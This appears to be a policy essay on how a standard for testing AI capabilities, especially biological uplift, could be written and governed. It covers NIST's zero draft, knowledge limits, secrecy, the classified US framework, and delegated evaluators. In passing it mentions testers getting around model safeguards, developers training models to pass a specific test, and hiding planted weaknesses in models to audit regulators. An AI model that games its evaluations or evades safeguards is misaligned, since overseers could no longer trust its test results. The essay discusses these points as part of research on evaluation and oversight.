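NIST writes zero drafts with public input before a formal committee begins work. The drafts are meant to combine open consultation with formal consensus. A committee that receives one should have less to write and fewer basic disagreements to resolve.

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) outlines a general framework and describes the route to an international standard. NIST would submit the finished draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposed it and SC 42 accepted it, the text would go through the usual consensus process, in which NIST would have no more influence than any other contributor to a national body. SC 42 could therefore remove a change that a specialist had persuaded NIST to make, unless someone there understood the reason for it. NIST could reduce this risk by sending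 a short explanation of each important choice with the draft.

The outline avoids detailed instructions on how to test because NIST thinks the methods are changing too quickly. It concentrates on definitions, such as the difference between evaluation in general and testing, which follows a strict, repeatable procedure. It also covers how an organisation should choose its objectives and methods, and puts the methods themselves in an appendix. This would make agreement easier and keep the standard from going out of date quickly. But two laboratories could both follow the framework and still give novices different tasks, tools and amounts of coaching.

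The zero drafts project was meant to save time, but progress has been slow. NIST announced it in March 2025 and took comments on the testing outline until that September. When NIST updated the project's page on 30 July 2026, it had released a full draft of the pilot's other document, on describing models and datasets, but only an outline for testing. In August it published NIST AI 200-2, a separate draft framework for organisations that want to design their own evaluations, and took comments on it until October (ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026)). Work on the framework may have taken up some of the same people's time, though NIST has not said so.

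The formal process can begin only after NIST has written the testing draft, revised it and found a committee to take it. Even if SC 42 accepted the draft in January 2027, a project on the 36-month track would not produce a standard until early 2030.

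## What no central committee can know

A testing standard published in 2030 will rest mostly on what its drafters knew in 2027 or 2028. Good voting rules, fair membership and well-run meetings help a committee use the knowledge it can get, but there is some knowledge it can't get, for four reasons.

| Why the committee lacks the knowledge | Example for an uplift standard | What can help |
|---|---|---|
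| It is scattered among many people | Which laboratory kits beginners use this year | Surveys and public comment |
| It is tacit | How a skilled tester gets good performance from a new model | Working alongside skilled testers |
| Someone withholds it | What intelligence agencies know about attackers | Groups with security clearance, limited disclosure |
| It does not exist yet | How much a model released in two years will help a novice | Running new tests |

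A committee will waste effort if it misidentifies why it lacks knowledge. For example, it might hold another round of public comment when the fact it needs is classified, or obtain security clearances when its members need to learn how to prompt a model.

### Scattered knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic account of scattered knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He was answering economists such as Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who thought a well-informed planning board could run an economy by setting prices and production targets. Hayek agreed that if one mind had all the relevant facts, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of calculation. But many of those facts concern a particular time and place, such as a half-empty lorry or a machine that stands idle on Fridays. They change quickly, and statistics leave them out by lumping unlike cases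 together. Hayek concluded that the people who know such facts should make the decisions that depend on them.

Those people also need to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought they could learn enough from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, even if they have never heard of the mine.

A standards committee faces the first half of this problem. The biologist who knew that 95% of beginners could complete Task A with the newest kits had the kind of knowledge Hayek described. She knew it from teaching beginners. It had become true only recently, and a general survey of laboratory skills would probably have missed it. Other people know how a model behaves in Swahili, or which step in a protocol fails in a humid room.

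Public comment is the usual remedy. In *Epistemic Humility as a Principle of Adaptive Regulation*, a post on the law blog Notice & Comment, the economist Lynne Kiesling and the law professor Yoon-Ho Alex Lee explain that US law requires agencies to invite comments on proposed rules partly because no agency could collect all the facts without asking the people affected. NIST's consultations on its guidance work in a similar way.

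Kiesling and Lee point out that an agency can't learn from comments how companies will respond to its rule or what technologies will appear, because nobody knows yet. Comments also reveal little tacit or withheld knowledge. A tester can't write down a skill she can't explain, and an intelligence officer who knows why a threat model is wrong may not be allowed to say so.

### Skill that written instructions do not carry

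The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge in the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. Cyclists stay upright by making constant small steering corrections that few of them could describe, and reading a description would not teach anyone to ride.

Scientists have the same difficulty with equipment. In *The TEA Set* (1974), Harry Collins, whose gravitational-wave experiment appeared above, studied laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded using only written sources. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser, though such contact was not always enough.

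Capability elicitation may involve a similar skill. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the main methods its testers used early on. They tried different prompts and settings, trained the model further on relevant examples, got around its safeguards, and built scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools and lets it work in several steps. A standard can list these methods more easily than it can define when a tester has used them well. The institute called it an open scientific question how far evaluations can bring out a model's full capabilities, and thought its testers were still far from what a well-motivated attacker might achieve.

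Scores can depend heavily on such choices. OpenAI reported in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. A tester with only the early scaffold would have measured less than a tenth of the score the same model reached with the better one.

Even small differences in a test's software can change a model's score. In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, compared three versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Meta's LLaMA-65B scored about 64% on two of them and 49% on the third. The versions formatted the questions slightly differently and used different methods to determine which answer the model had chosen.

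These examples show that the setup matters, but only some of the knowledge behind it is tacit. Once somebody publishes a good scaffold, anyone can download it and get a similar score with the same model. The tacit part is the judgment that led to it, such as noticing from a few failed attempts that the model keeps losing track of its files. A committee can copy last year's best setup into an annex, but a new model may need a different one, and finding it takes judgment that the annex doesn't contain.

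The institute's own procedure reflected this. Before its staff had access to the model, they wrote and approved most of each evaluation, including the tasks, the scoring and an elicitation protocol. They left the final prompts and settings open because they could find these only by working with the model. They also wanted regular technical discussions with the company staff who knew the model best. Written reports would presumably have been easier to arrange, so the institute must have expected to learn something from conversation that it could not learn from reports.

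A committee can reduce the problem without putting testers' skill into words. It could require testers to qualify on an older model first. If skilled teams have reached 60% on a benchmark with that model, a new team that reaches only 45% is not ready to test the next one. The committee could also ask two teams to work separately. If one gets 41% and the other 58%, the first missed something, and the higher score is the better guide to what an attacker could do, as long as the second team tuned its methods on different questions from those in the final test. Neither method shows how much of the model's ability all the teams missed.

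### Secrets and dangerous findings

Developers withhold trade secrets from a committee, such as how they trained a model and how they get the best results from it. Governments classify what they know about attackers. The AI Security Institute notes that detailed risk modelling often requires highly sensitive information about threat actors and specific paths to harm. Biologists may hold back a finding because publishing it could help somebody cause an epidemic.

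Evaluators withhold information too, because a developer that sees the test questions in advance could train a model on them. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government's contribution to the International Network's series, therefore recommends keeping some questions private. It adds that developers could use published questions to generate many similar ones for training, so evaluators may have to withhold a large proportion.

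The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three levels of disclosure for biological tests.

| Level | Who sees the information | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The research question, general methods, participants' backgrounds, main findings and limitations |
| Trusted networks | Relevant government agencies, selected researchers, other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, an outline of the elicitation |
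| Private | The developer and, where appropriate, the evaluator or government agencies | Weaknesses in a specific model, training data, private test questions |

Under this arrangement, a public uplift standard would include the statistics but omit much of the biology. Full threat models and detailed methods for uplift studies belong to the second level, and the Forum thinks evaluators should sometimes keep those methods entirely private. The committee could publish the task it chose but might not be able to explain why that task is a fair substitute for the dangerous one.

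The specialists the Forum consulted disagreed about whether evaluators should publish their elicitation methods. Many wanted them published because readers need them to interpret a score, but there was too little agreement to put them in the public tier. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing the number of hours testers spent, or general principles such as whether the model had tools. A reader could then tell a two-hour effort from a two-month one. But if skill at elicitation is partly tacit, the number of hours is a poor measure of how well testers used them.

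The right level of disclosure can also depend on the result. Some experts told the Forum that evaluators should disclose more when they claim a model *cannot* do something dangerous, since publishing is then less risky and outsiders need to check the claim. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the evaluators might publish little more than the overall level of risk. This is sensible for each report but distorts the public record. Suppose evaluators test ten models and get alarming results for three. Outside scientists could find mistakes in the seven reassuring reports, but not in the three alarming ones, which matter most.

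The Forum's members also have an interest in which information it restricts. They develop the models being tested, and a weakness that would help an attacker would usually embarrass the company too. The Forum cites commercial confidentiality as well as danger as reasons for limiting access to some material, such as private datasets. A committee could ask someone outside the company to confirm that a finding is dangerous before accepting that it must stay private.

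### Using a secret without publishing it

Groups with security clearance, such as the American TRAINS taskforce, can discuss classified evidence among themselves. A committee outside the group can still use what they know, for example by asking the cleared specialists to choose between options without giving reasons. The uplift committee could send them five harmless laboratory tasks and ask which one best matches the step that stops real attackers. An attacker who read the standard would learn something from the choice, but far less than from a full threat model.

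Cleared specialists could also write the test and run it themselves, so the developer learns only the score. For less sensitive material, Paul Bricman's *Hashmarks* (2023) describes a method that lets developers do the checking. It works like this:

1. Specialists write questions with short, exact answers.
2. A computer converts each answer into a hash, a string of characters that is easy to calculate from the answer but very hard to turn back into it.
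3. The specialists publish the questions and the hashes, but not the answers.
4. A developer asks its model a question, hashes the reply, and checks whether the two hashes match.

The developer can check the model's answers against the hashes without receiving an answer key. But anyone can also hash guesses and look for a match, so if there are only 10,000 plausible answers, a computer that takes a full second for each could try them all in under three hours. The questions themselves may also reveal some of what the hashing is meant to hide, and the method can't test whether a novice succeeds in a laboratory.

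All these methods make it hard for outsiders to find mistakes. If the cleared group had chosen Task A because it didn't know about the newest kits, the biologist who did know might never have learned what the group had assumed. ISED recommends that evaluators who cannot release dangerous data at least publish how they created and checked it, and perhaps some synthetic examples. That would help a biologist see what kind of task the group had in mind, though she would have to trust that the examples resembled the real ones.

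### The unpublished US framework

The United States tried a much more secretive approach in 2026. President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework for early government access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the testing process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order ruled out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

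According to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, soon told the government's existing testing centre, now called CAISSI, to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. The centre continued to test models internally.

The administration finished the framework in early August and decided not to publish it. On 4 August officials discussed it in Washington with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, as Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the text three days later under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September.

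The government handed over 132 pages of records in mid-September, but the commentator Gary Marcus, who received copies, described the framework as only "very partly" revealed (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). On 30 October it refused to release another 30 records (60 pages). *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that these include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government argued that releasing protected material could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cited commercial confidentiality, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privacy of its internal deliberations. Most of the other records were emails naming the trusted partners that could use a model early. The government said it had drawn these names from companies' confidential customer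 lists.

Critics have raised several different objections:

- Developers cannot plan. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, argues that a developer should be able to predict before it finishes training a model whether the government will want to review it, and should get written reasons it can challenge (De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).
- Mistakes may survive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside specialists can catch errors.
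- Secrecy may favour large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers, although Forlini notes that some smaller companies attended the August meeting.
- Congress lacks information. A coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that legislators need to see the framework while they are writing rules for the same models (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).
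- Foreign governments may lose access. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that it is unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with them. If it does, the International Network could not run some of its joint tests.

There is a case for some secrecy. A columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* thinks there is little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. He sees the framework mainly as a way for the government to learn early what new models can do, which could help with both cyberattack and defence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the review of his company's Astra model "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. His comment is favourable evidence, but he has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the reviewers.

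The case for secrecy is much stronger for the test questions than for the procedure. De Mooy compares the framework with export controls, under which the US government has published thresholds, such as encryption key length, but kept its assessment methods classified. Developers can plan around a public threshold, and some will design models to fall just below it. De Mooy therefore suggests using such a threshold only to decide which models to examine, alongside tests of dangerous capabilities. The length of a review, the possible outcomes and the route of appeal seem even safer to publish, since it's hard to see how an attacker would use them.

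The Federation of American Scientists proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the NSA's standard. They could do this even if the tests stay classified, because they already have secure buildings, cleared staff and relevant experience, and they could do it without taking money from the developers. The check would add time and cost, and the centres might hesitate to contradict the defence department because they depend on it for much of their work. Still, a second group of specialists could notice a bad assumption.

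### Knowledge that does not exist yet

The US framework took 60 days, partly because the agencies asked for no public comments. Committees that do ask usually take much longer, and the models they write about keep changing. If a measured ability doubles every D months and drafting takes T months, the ability grows by a factor of

2^(T/D)

before the standard comes out. With D = 4 and T = 24, this is 2⁶, or 64.

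METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives a measured value for D. METR timed skilled people on software tasks, then estimated the length of task each model could complete with a 50% success rate. This length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the data for 2024 and early 2025 suggested a doubling time closer to four months. The table combines both rates with actual drafting times or official schedules.

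| Document | T | Growth if D = 7 | Growth if D = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework | 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| EU Code, from first draft to publication | 8 months | 2.2 times | 4 times |
| ISO standard on the shortest schedule | 18 months | 6 times | 23 times |
| ISO standard on the middle schedule | 24 months | 11 times | 64 times |
| ISO standard on the longest schedule | 36 months | 35 times | 512 times |

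Suppose a committee chooses software tasks that take a skilled person about two hours, because the best models can do half of them. After 36 months at the slower rate, the best models could do half of the tasks that take 70 hours. Nearly every new model would get full marks on the committee's test, so the scores would no longer distinguish them. To keep this task length from growing more than fourfold before the test is ready, the committee would have to finish it within 14 months at the slower rate or eight at the faster one.

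The calculation relies on METR's measurements of software tasks, and other abilities may grow at different rates. The length of task a model can complete also doesn't measure how dangerous it is. Language models had improved enormously by mid-2025, yet in Active Site's trial they gave novices no detectable help in the laboratory. A committee that had raised its estimate of biological risk in line with METR's curve would have badly overestimated the risk from those models. The rate may also have changed since early 2025, and it may not stay constant for the three years it takes to write a standard.

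Delay also harms some clauses more than others. A requirement to report a score's uncertainty should be as useful in 2030 as it is now, but a list of tasks or a recommended scaffold may be obsolete before the committee votes on it. This difference supports NIST's decision to put testing methods in an appendix to its zero draft.

A committee can also plan for some growth in models' abilities by including tasks far too hard for today's models and giving partial credit for completing some of the steps. The AI Security Institute recommends this so that testers can see a model approaching a threshold before it crosses it. But somebody has to guess which hard tasks will matter, and the biosecurity experts' forecasts about the VCT suggest that such guesses can be badly wrong.

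Some of what the committee doesn't know depends on the standard itself. If the committee publishes a threshold of 15 percentage points, developers may add safeguards, hold back a model, or train it to refuse the specific task in the trial. Research beforehand could not show which they will choose, because they have not yet faced the decision.

### What the argument does not prove

Hayek's argument can seem to show that nobody should write standards centrally. *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, takes roughly this view of AI regulation. It argues that neither federal nor state officials know enough to regulate AI effectively, and that politics would turn limited oversight into extensive control.

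But a standard on uplift trials specifies how to measure one thing, and people can then make different decisions based on the result. Such a standard does not do the job of a price system, unlike a planning board, which has to decide what everyone produces. Hayek himself accepted some kinds of general rules. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he wrote that banning certain poisons, or requiring precautions in their use, was compatible with a competitive economy.

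A market price also could not replace the standard. Buyers who care whether a model writes good software can try several and pay for the best, so their purchases pool scattered knowledge about that ability without a committee. Nobody buys a lower chance of an epidemic in the same way, because most of the victims would never have bought the model, and a developer that reduced the risk would receive little of the benefit.

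The knowledge problem also affects anyone who might replace the committee. Without a standard, each developer has to choose its own laboratory task and threshold, with even less access to classified evidence and no better ability to predict the future. Hayek's argument is therefore most useful for deciding what to put in the standard. A committee can readily define uplift or require a control group, because these choices need little local knowledge and are more useful when everyone makes the same ones. It knows too little to prescribe prompts for a model it has never seen, and could leave that choice to people who work more closely with the model.

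Kiesling and Lee draw a similar conclusion for regulators in general. They argue that an agency aware of its ignorance should still act, since certainty may never come, but should write rules that it can correct, for example by using pilots or expiry dates.

### Whether AI could bring the knowledge together

AI may change how much a central body can know. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens two traditional reasons for leaving decisions to people on the spot, because it can turn local know-how into data that others can copy and can process far more information than a human manager. For example, they suggest that a shopkeeper once knew more about local stock and customers than any distant executive, but that Walmart's analysts can now know more than the shopkeeper by using detailed sales data.

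Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make the argument precise with a model of a headquarters and two local managers. Each manager decides how much effort to put into improving a site, and a manager who owns the site has a stronger bargaining position when they divide the proceeds. Two numbers determine who should own the sites:

- λ (at least 1) is how many times more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters directs both sites together.
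- α (between 0 and 1) is the share of the effort's value that a manager could obtain without headquarters.

Leaving out the terms that are the same either way, a manager's incentive is proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns the sites and to 1/6 + α/2 if the managers do. Central ownership gives managers the stronger incentive when

λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters itself always has a stronger incentive when it owns the sites, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better. If managers could get 20% of the value on their own, coordination has to make their effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

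The result changes if managers cannot pass on essential knowledge. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning a site without its manager, the advantage of coordination no longer enters the comparison, and local ownership is always better. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use this case to represent Hayek's argument. They argue that AI moves the economy towards the first case by making the knowledge transferable.

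In the uplift committee's case, the testing laboratories would take the place of the managers, and their local knowledge would be skill in elicitation. Suppose the laboratories recorded every prompt, failure and correction over thousands of sessions. A model trained on these records might learn to find a good setup for a new system, and the committee could distribute that model with the standard. Laboratories would then get more comparable results even if nobody could explain the skill.

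The analogy is loose, because a committee does not own laboratories or share profits with them, but the model's focus on incentives is still useful. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralisation can weaken people's reasons to invest in their own skills. If every laboratory used the committee's automated tester, fewer people might learn to do elicitation themselves, leaving fewer to notice when the tester stopped working well.

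The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* argues that computing power was never the main obstacle to getting the knowledge planners lacked. It argues that Lange made a similar mistake about early computers in the 1960s, when he suggested that one could solve a planner's equations in less than half a second. One of its main arguments is about judgment. Years spent in the same town may let a bank manager sense that a borrower is hiding something, but a recording of the meeting includes only what somebody thought worth recording. At the laboratories, a log of prompts would similarly leave out whatever the tester noticed but did not type.

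This argument shows that data can be incomplete, but it is weaker as a claim about what AI can never learn. The institute acknowledges that Polanyi considered driving a skill that theory could not replace, and that cars now drive themselves, but it replies that driving is simpler than understanding people. Elicitation is probably closer to driving in one important respect, because a system can try thousands of setups and see which score best. If it can find good setups this way, it does not have to imitate a human tester's judgment.

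The institute's other main argument, taken from Hayek, is that some knowledge comes into existence only when people act. Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but the company launched the Walkman anyway and customers bought it. In Active Site's trial, a close parallel for committees, far fewer novices succeeded with language models than the median forecaster had expected. Better data processing might have improved the forecast, but somebody still had to run the trial to learn the result.

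AI could shorten this work, and so reduce T, by helping to design trials, analyse results and draft the text. The same tools also help developers build the next model, so D may fall too. If both halved, the ability would still grow by the same factor during drafting. Withheld knowledge would change least, since a better model does not give a committee the right to read a classified file or a company's private results.

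## Leaving decisions to bodies closer to the knowledge

A central committee can decide what testing should achieve and leave the method to people who work with the models. For biological uplift, a public body would define uplift and decide how much is acceptable. Specialist evaluators would choose the tools, prompts and coaching, and change them as needed for new models.

Several proposals for delegating these decisions differ mainly in who chooses the method and who can revoke that power.

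| Design | What the centre decides | What others decide | Knowledge limit it eases | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market | Required outcomes and licences | Competing private regulators choose the tests | Scattered and tacit knowledge | Regulators win customers by being lenient |
| State-approved verification organisations | Baseline standards and who may verify | The organisations turn standards into tests | Knowledge that does not exist yet | The state cannot tell good tests from bad ones |
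| Evaluators inside companies | Rights of access | Evaluators choose what to examine and when | Tacit and withheld knowledge | Evaluators adopt the company's outlook |
| Supervised self-regulation | A government supervisor approves or replaces rules | An industry-funded body writes rules and runs tests | Tacit and withheld knowledge | Developers gain control of the board |
| Industry authority without a supervisor | Very little | The authority chooses both goals and methods | Tacit and withheld knowledge | Nobody can overrule it |
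| Evaluators' own standards | Whether to require them | Evaluators set the conditions for their work | Tacit knowledge | Developers hire someone less strict |

### Better information against different aims

An evaluator who knows more than the committee may also have different goals. Economists have studied this problem in companies, where a manager decides whether to leave a choice to a better-informed employee. Wouter Dessein's model in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) is easy to adapt to testing.

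Suppose the best number of hours to spend on capability elicitation varies between models and is equally likely to be anything from 40 to 160. The committee cannot tell which number is right for a particular model, but the evaluator can. However, the developer pays the evaluator and is in a hurry, so the evaluator prefers to spend 20 hours fewer than is best. The table shows the average squared error, which gives large errors more weight than small ones, for this evaluator and for one who prefers to spend 40 hours fewer than is best.

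| Arrangement | Evaluator prefers 20 hours too few | Evaluator prefers 40 hours too few |
|---|---|---|
| The committee prescribes 100 hours for every model | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| The committee asks the evaluator, then decides | 700 | 1,200 |
| The evaluator decides | 400 | 1,600 |
| The evaluator decides, above a minimum | 311 | 889 |

If the committee prescribes 100 hours every time, the average squared error is 120²/12 = 1,200. If the first evaluator decides, every test is 20 hours too short, so the error is 20² = 400. Delegation is better than the fixed rule as long as the evaluator wants to cut less than about 35 hours from each test.

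If the committee asked for advice and simply added 20 hours to the evaluator's number, the evaluator would start giving lower numbers, so the committee can't rely on exact figures. The most the evaluator can credibly tell it is whether the best number is above or below 140. The committee then chooses 150 hours if the answer is above and 90 if it is below. An evaluator who knows that exactly 140 is best would prefer 120, which is equally far from both, and so has nothing to gain by lying. In this version of the model, letting the evaluator decide is better than asking for advice whenever the advice contains any information.

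The best arrangement in the table is a minimum of 60 hours for the first evaluator and 80 for the second. The committee should not give the second evaluator a free choice, but delegating to that evaluator with a minimum still works better than the fixed rule. The example favors delegation, though, because it assumes that the evaluator knows the right number exactly and that the committee knows how far the evaluator's aims differ from its own.

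Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from the real authority of someone whose advice others follow because that person knows more. The paper implies that evaluators have more reason to invent a better test if they expect to be able to use it. A committee that keeps the right to overrule them can stop bad tests, but will probably get fewer good ones.

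### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic propose a market in which AI companies have to buy oversight from private regulators. They think governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules and industry lacks the democratic authority to decide which risks the public should accept. Governments would therefore set the outcomes and license regulators that can show their methods achieve them. Each company would choose a licensed regulator and could switch to another. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and the threat of losing their licence is meant to keep them from competing on leniency.

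One of their examples is testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons. The government would start with the broad principle that testing must give high confidence that non-state attackers cannot get such help from the model, even with the best known methods of attack. An expert group would judge licence applicants against this principle, deciding what "high confidence" means as it went along. It could add specific measurements once it had seen several approaches.

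Licensing private regulators could help with both scattered and tacit knowledge. An engineer who has spent years getting the best performance out of models could leave a developer and start a testing company, bringing skills that no written standard contains. Investors could back several methods at once, whereas a committee usually has to choose one. Countries wouldn't have to agree on a method either, because each could license the regulators it trusted. A company could then choose a regulator licensed in all its main markets.

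The proposal works best where governments can observe outcomes. If self-driving cars overseen by one regulator crash more often than those overseen by another, officials will eventually notice. But biological attacks are so rare that a regulator with useless tests could have a perfect record for decades. The licensing group would then have to judge the tests, which requires much of the knowledge the government was hoping to leave to the regulators.

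A government could get around part of this problem by planting weaknesses in models. Its laboratories could train models to have harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities, hide these from ordinary questioning, and see which regulators find them. If a regulator had to find at least eight of ten to pass, one that finds each weakness 90% of the time would have a 93% chance of passing, while one that finds each half the time would have only about a 5% chance. Hadfield and Clark suggest something similar for drones, with officials trying to break into the software themselves. The method only measures how well regulators find the kinds of weakness the government thought of planting.

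Competition may also fail because there are too few customers. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three developers could not support a competitive market, and only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. They suggest limiting each regulator's market share and making it easier for developers to switch regulators. Even so, a developer that provides a third of a regulator's income has considerable influence over it.

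### California's verification organisations

California is running the first large test of a similar idea. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating "independent verification organisations". CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes these as bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks and in identifying the measurements and methods for doing so. The agency must convene working groups to gather outside views on standards and criteria, and the organisations must report annually to the agency and the legislature.

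A second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Newsom has ordered agencies to fast-track both laws (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Speed matters because the original deadline is almost 16 months after the signing, and in that time the length of software task that models can complete would grow between 5 and 16 times at METR's two rates of progress. The delay does less damage than it would to a fixed test, because the organisations could update their methods once they had started work.

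Newsom also asked four outside experts to advise on further steps, and the state published the resulting report in November. It recommends that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency. Licensed verification organisations would turn those standards into tests, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports. The state could revoke the licence of an organisation that lost its independence or lacked technical skill. These measures require new legislation.

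In the elicitation example, California would set the minimum and let specialists choose above it. It is hard to write a minimum that has real force and stays current. "Testers must use adequate elicitation" would leave a biased evaluator free to do very little, while a required number of hours could become pointless once software could do the same work in minutes. A qualifying test on an older model would be a better minimum because it measures skill directly.

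The report's support for the idea is not entirely independent of the original proposal. Hadfield, one of the four experts, has also written in favour of verification organisations with Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee names Fathom as the sponsor of SB 813. These ties are not evidence of wrongdoing, and people with relevant expertise often work together.

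### Evaluators inside the companies

One question for Newsom's experts was whether to require evaluators to work inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. According to published summaries, the experts recommended independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, with sufficient access to the models. Neither the governor's announcement nor CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* mentions a requirement to place evaluators inside companies. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the proposal "independent lab monitors", which could describe either arrangement.

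The SAFE AI Act, a draft federal bill, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Two rival bills, MONITOR and FRONTIER, would rely on independent verification organisations instead. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

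Anthropic has already promised third-party evaluators permanent access at the level of its own employees. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) quotes the statement in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this promise. The commitment is voluntary, so the company could presumably withdraw it.

Working inside a company could give evaluators knowledge that is hard to get any other way. Suppose a developer's engineers have tried 40 ways of giving a model laboratory software, and two of them doubled its score on planning experiments. An outside team with two weeks of access might never try either. An evaluator in the same office could hear about both from the engineers, ask why the others failed, and notice if the company left the successful ones out of its safety report. The evaluator could also test early versions before release,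 while there is still time to change the model.

But an evaluator who spends years in a company's office may come to see its problems as the staff do. The evaluator also needs the staff's help with daily work and may hope to join the company later. In the elicitation example, the evaluator would learn more, but their aims would also move closer to the company's, which could outweigh the gain in knowledge. Rotating evaluators between companies would limit this, although each newcomer would need time to learn the systems. An outside employer should pay the evaluators, and they should be able to report to regulators without the company's approval.

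Evaluators inside a company also learn trade secrets and dangerous details, which restricts what they can tell a standards committee. They could still warn that a draft's elicitation instructions would miss an important ability, even if they couldn't say which one. A committee that received the same warning from evaluators at three companies would have a good reason to change the text.

### A self-regulatory body on the FINRA model

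In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different arrangement in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He called for a US standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. FINRA's members fund it, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

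The AI body would choose benchmarks to identify the most advanced models. At first, developers would voluntarily submit those models for tests of cyber, biological and other dangerous abilities up to 30 days before release. Passing could become compulsory once the tests had proved reliable. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter, initially with developers' help. Eventually it would write its own tests and keep them secret so that developers could not train for them. Industry would provide most of the money, which Hassabis thinks the body needs to hire leading specialists and test at large scale.

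This would bring developers' knowledge into the tests much faster than a formal committee could. But 30 days is too short to run a laboratory trial of biological uplift like Active Site's. The body would have to rely on benchmarks during the review, or run trials on an earlier version of the model and judge how much the final version had changed.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept that a FINRA-style body could work but think the proposal leaves the most important choices open. They are concerned about independence, secret findings, the trust of the public and allies, access to models and skilled staff, and the immature science of measurement. Vinh Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Elham Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser.

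Their main remedy is to separate three jobs. Neutral funders, not industry, would pay for defining "safe" and "tested". Industry could pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of serving the public interest would carry out the evaluations. A small group with security clearance would use secret intelligence to improve the tests, but the government would not write them. The body would publish general ratings, give confidential findings to the developer and classify the details of dangerous abilities.

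Mark Thomas (2026) proposed a version of the model in April and supports it in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, but finds the later plans short on institutional detail. Thomas focuses on the board and the supervisor. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from industry. If the industry members vote together, they need only two public members for a majority, so a nominal public majority is weak protection. Nguyen and colleagues add that public members can develop conflicts of interest over time.

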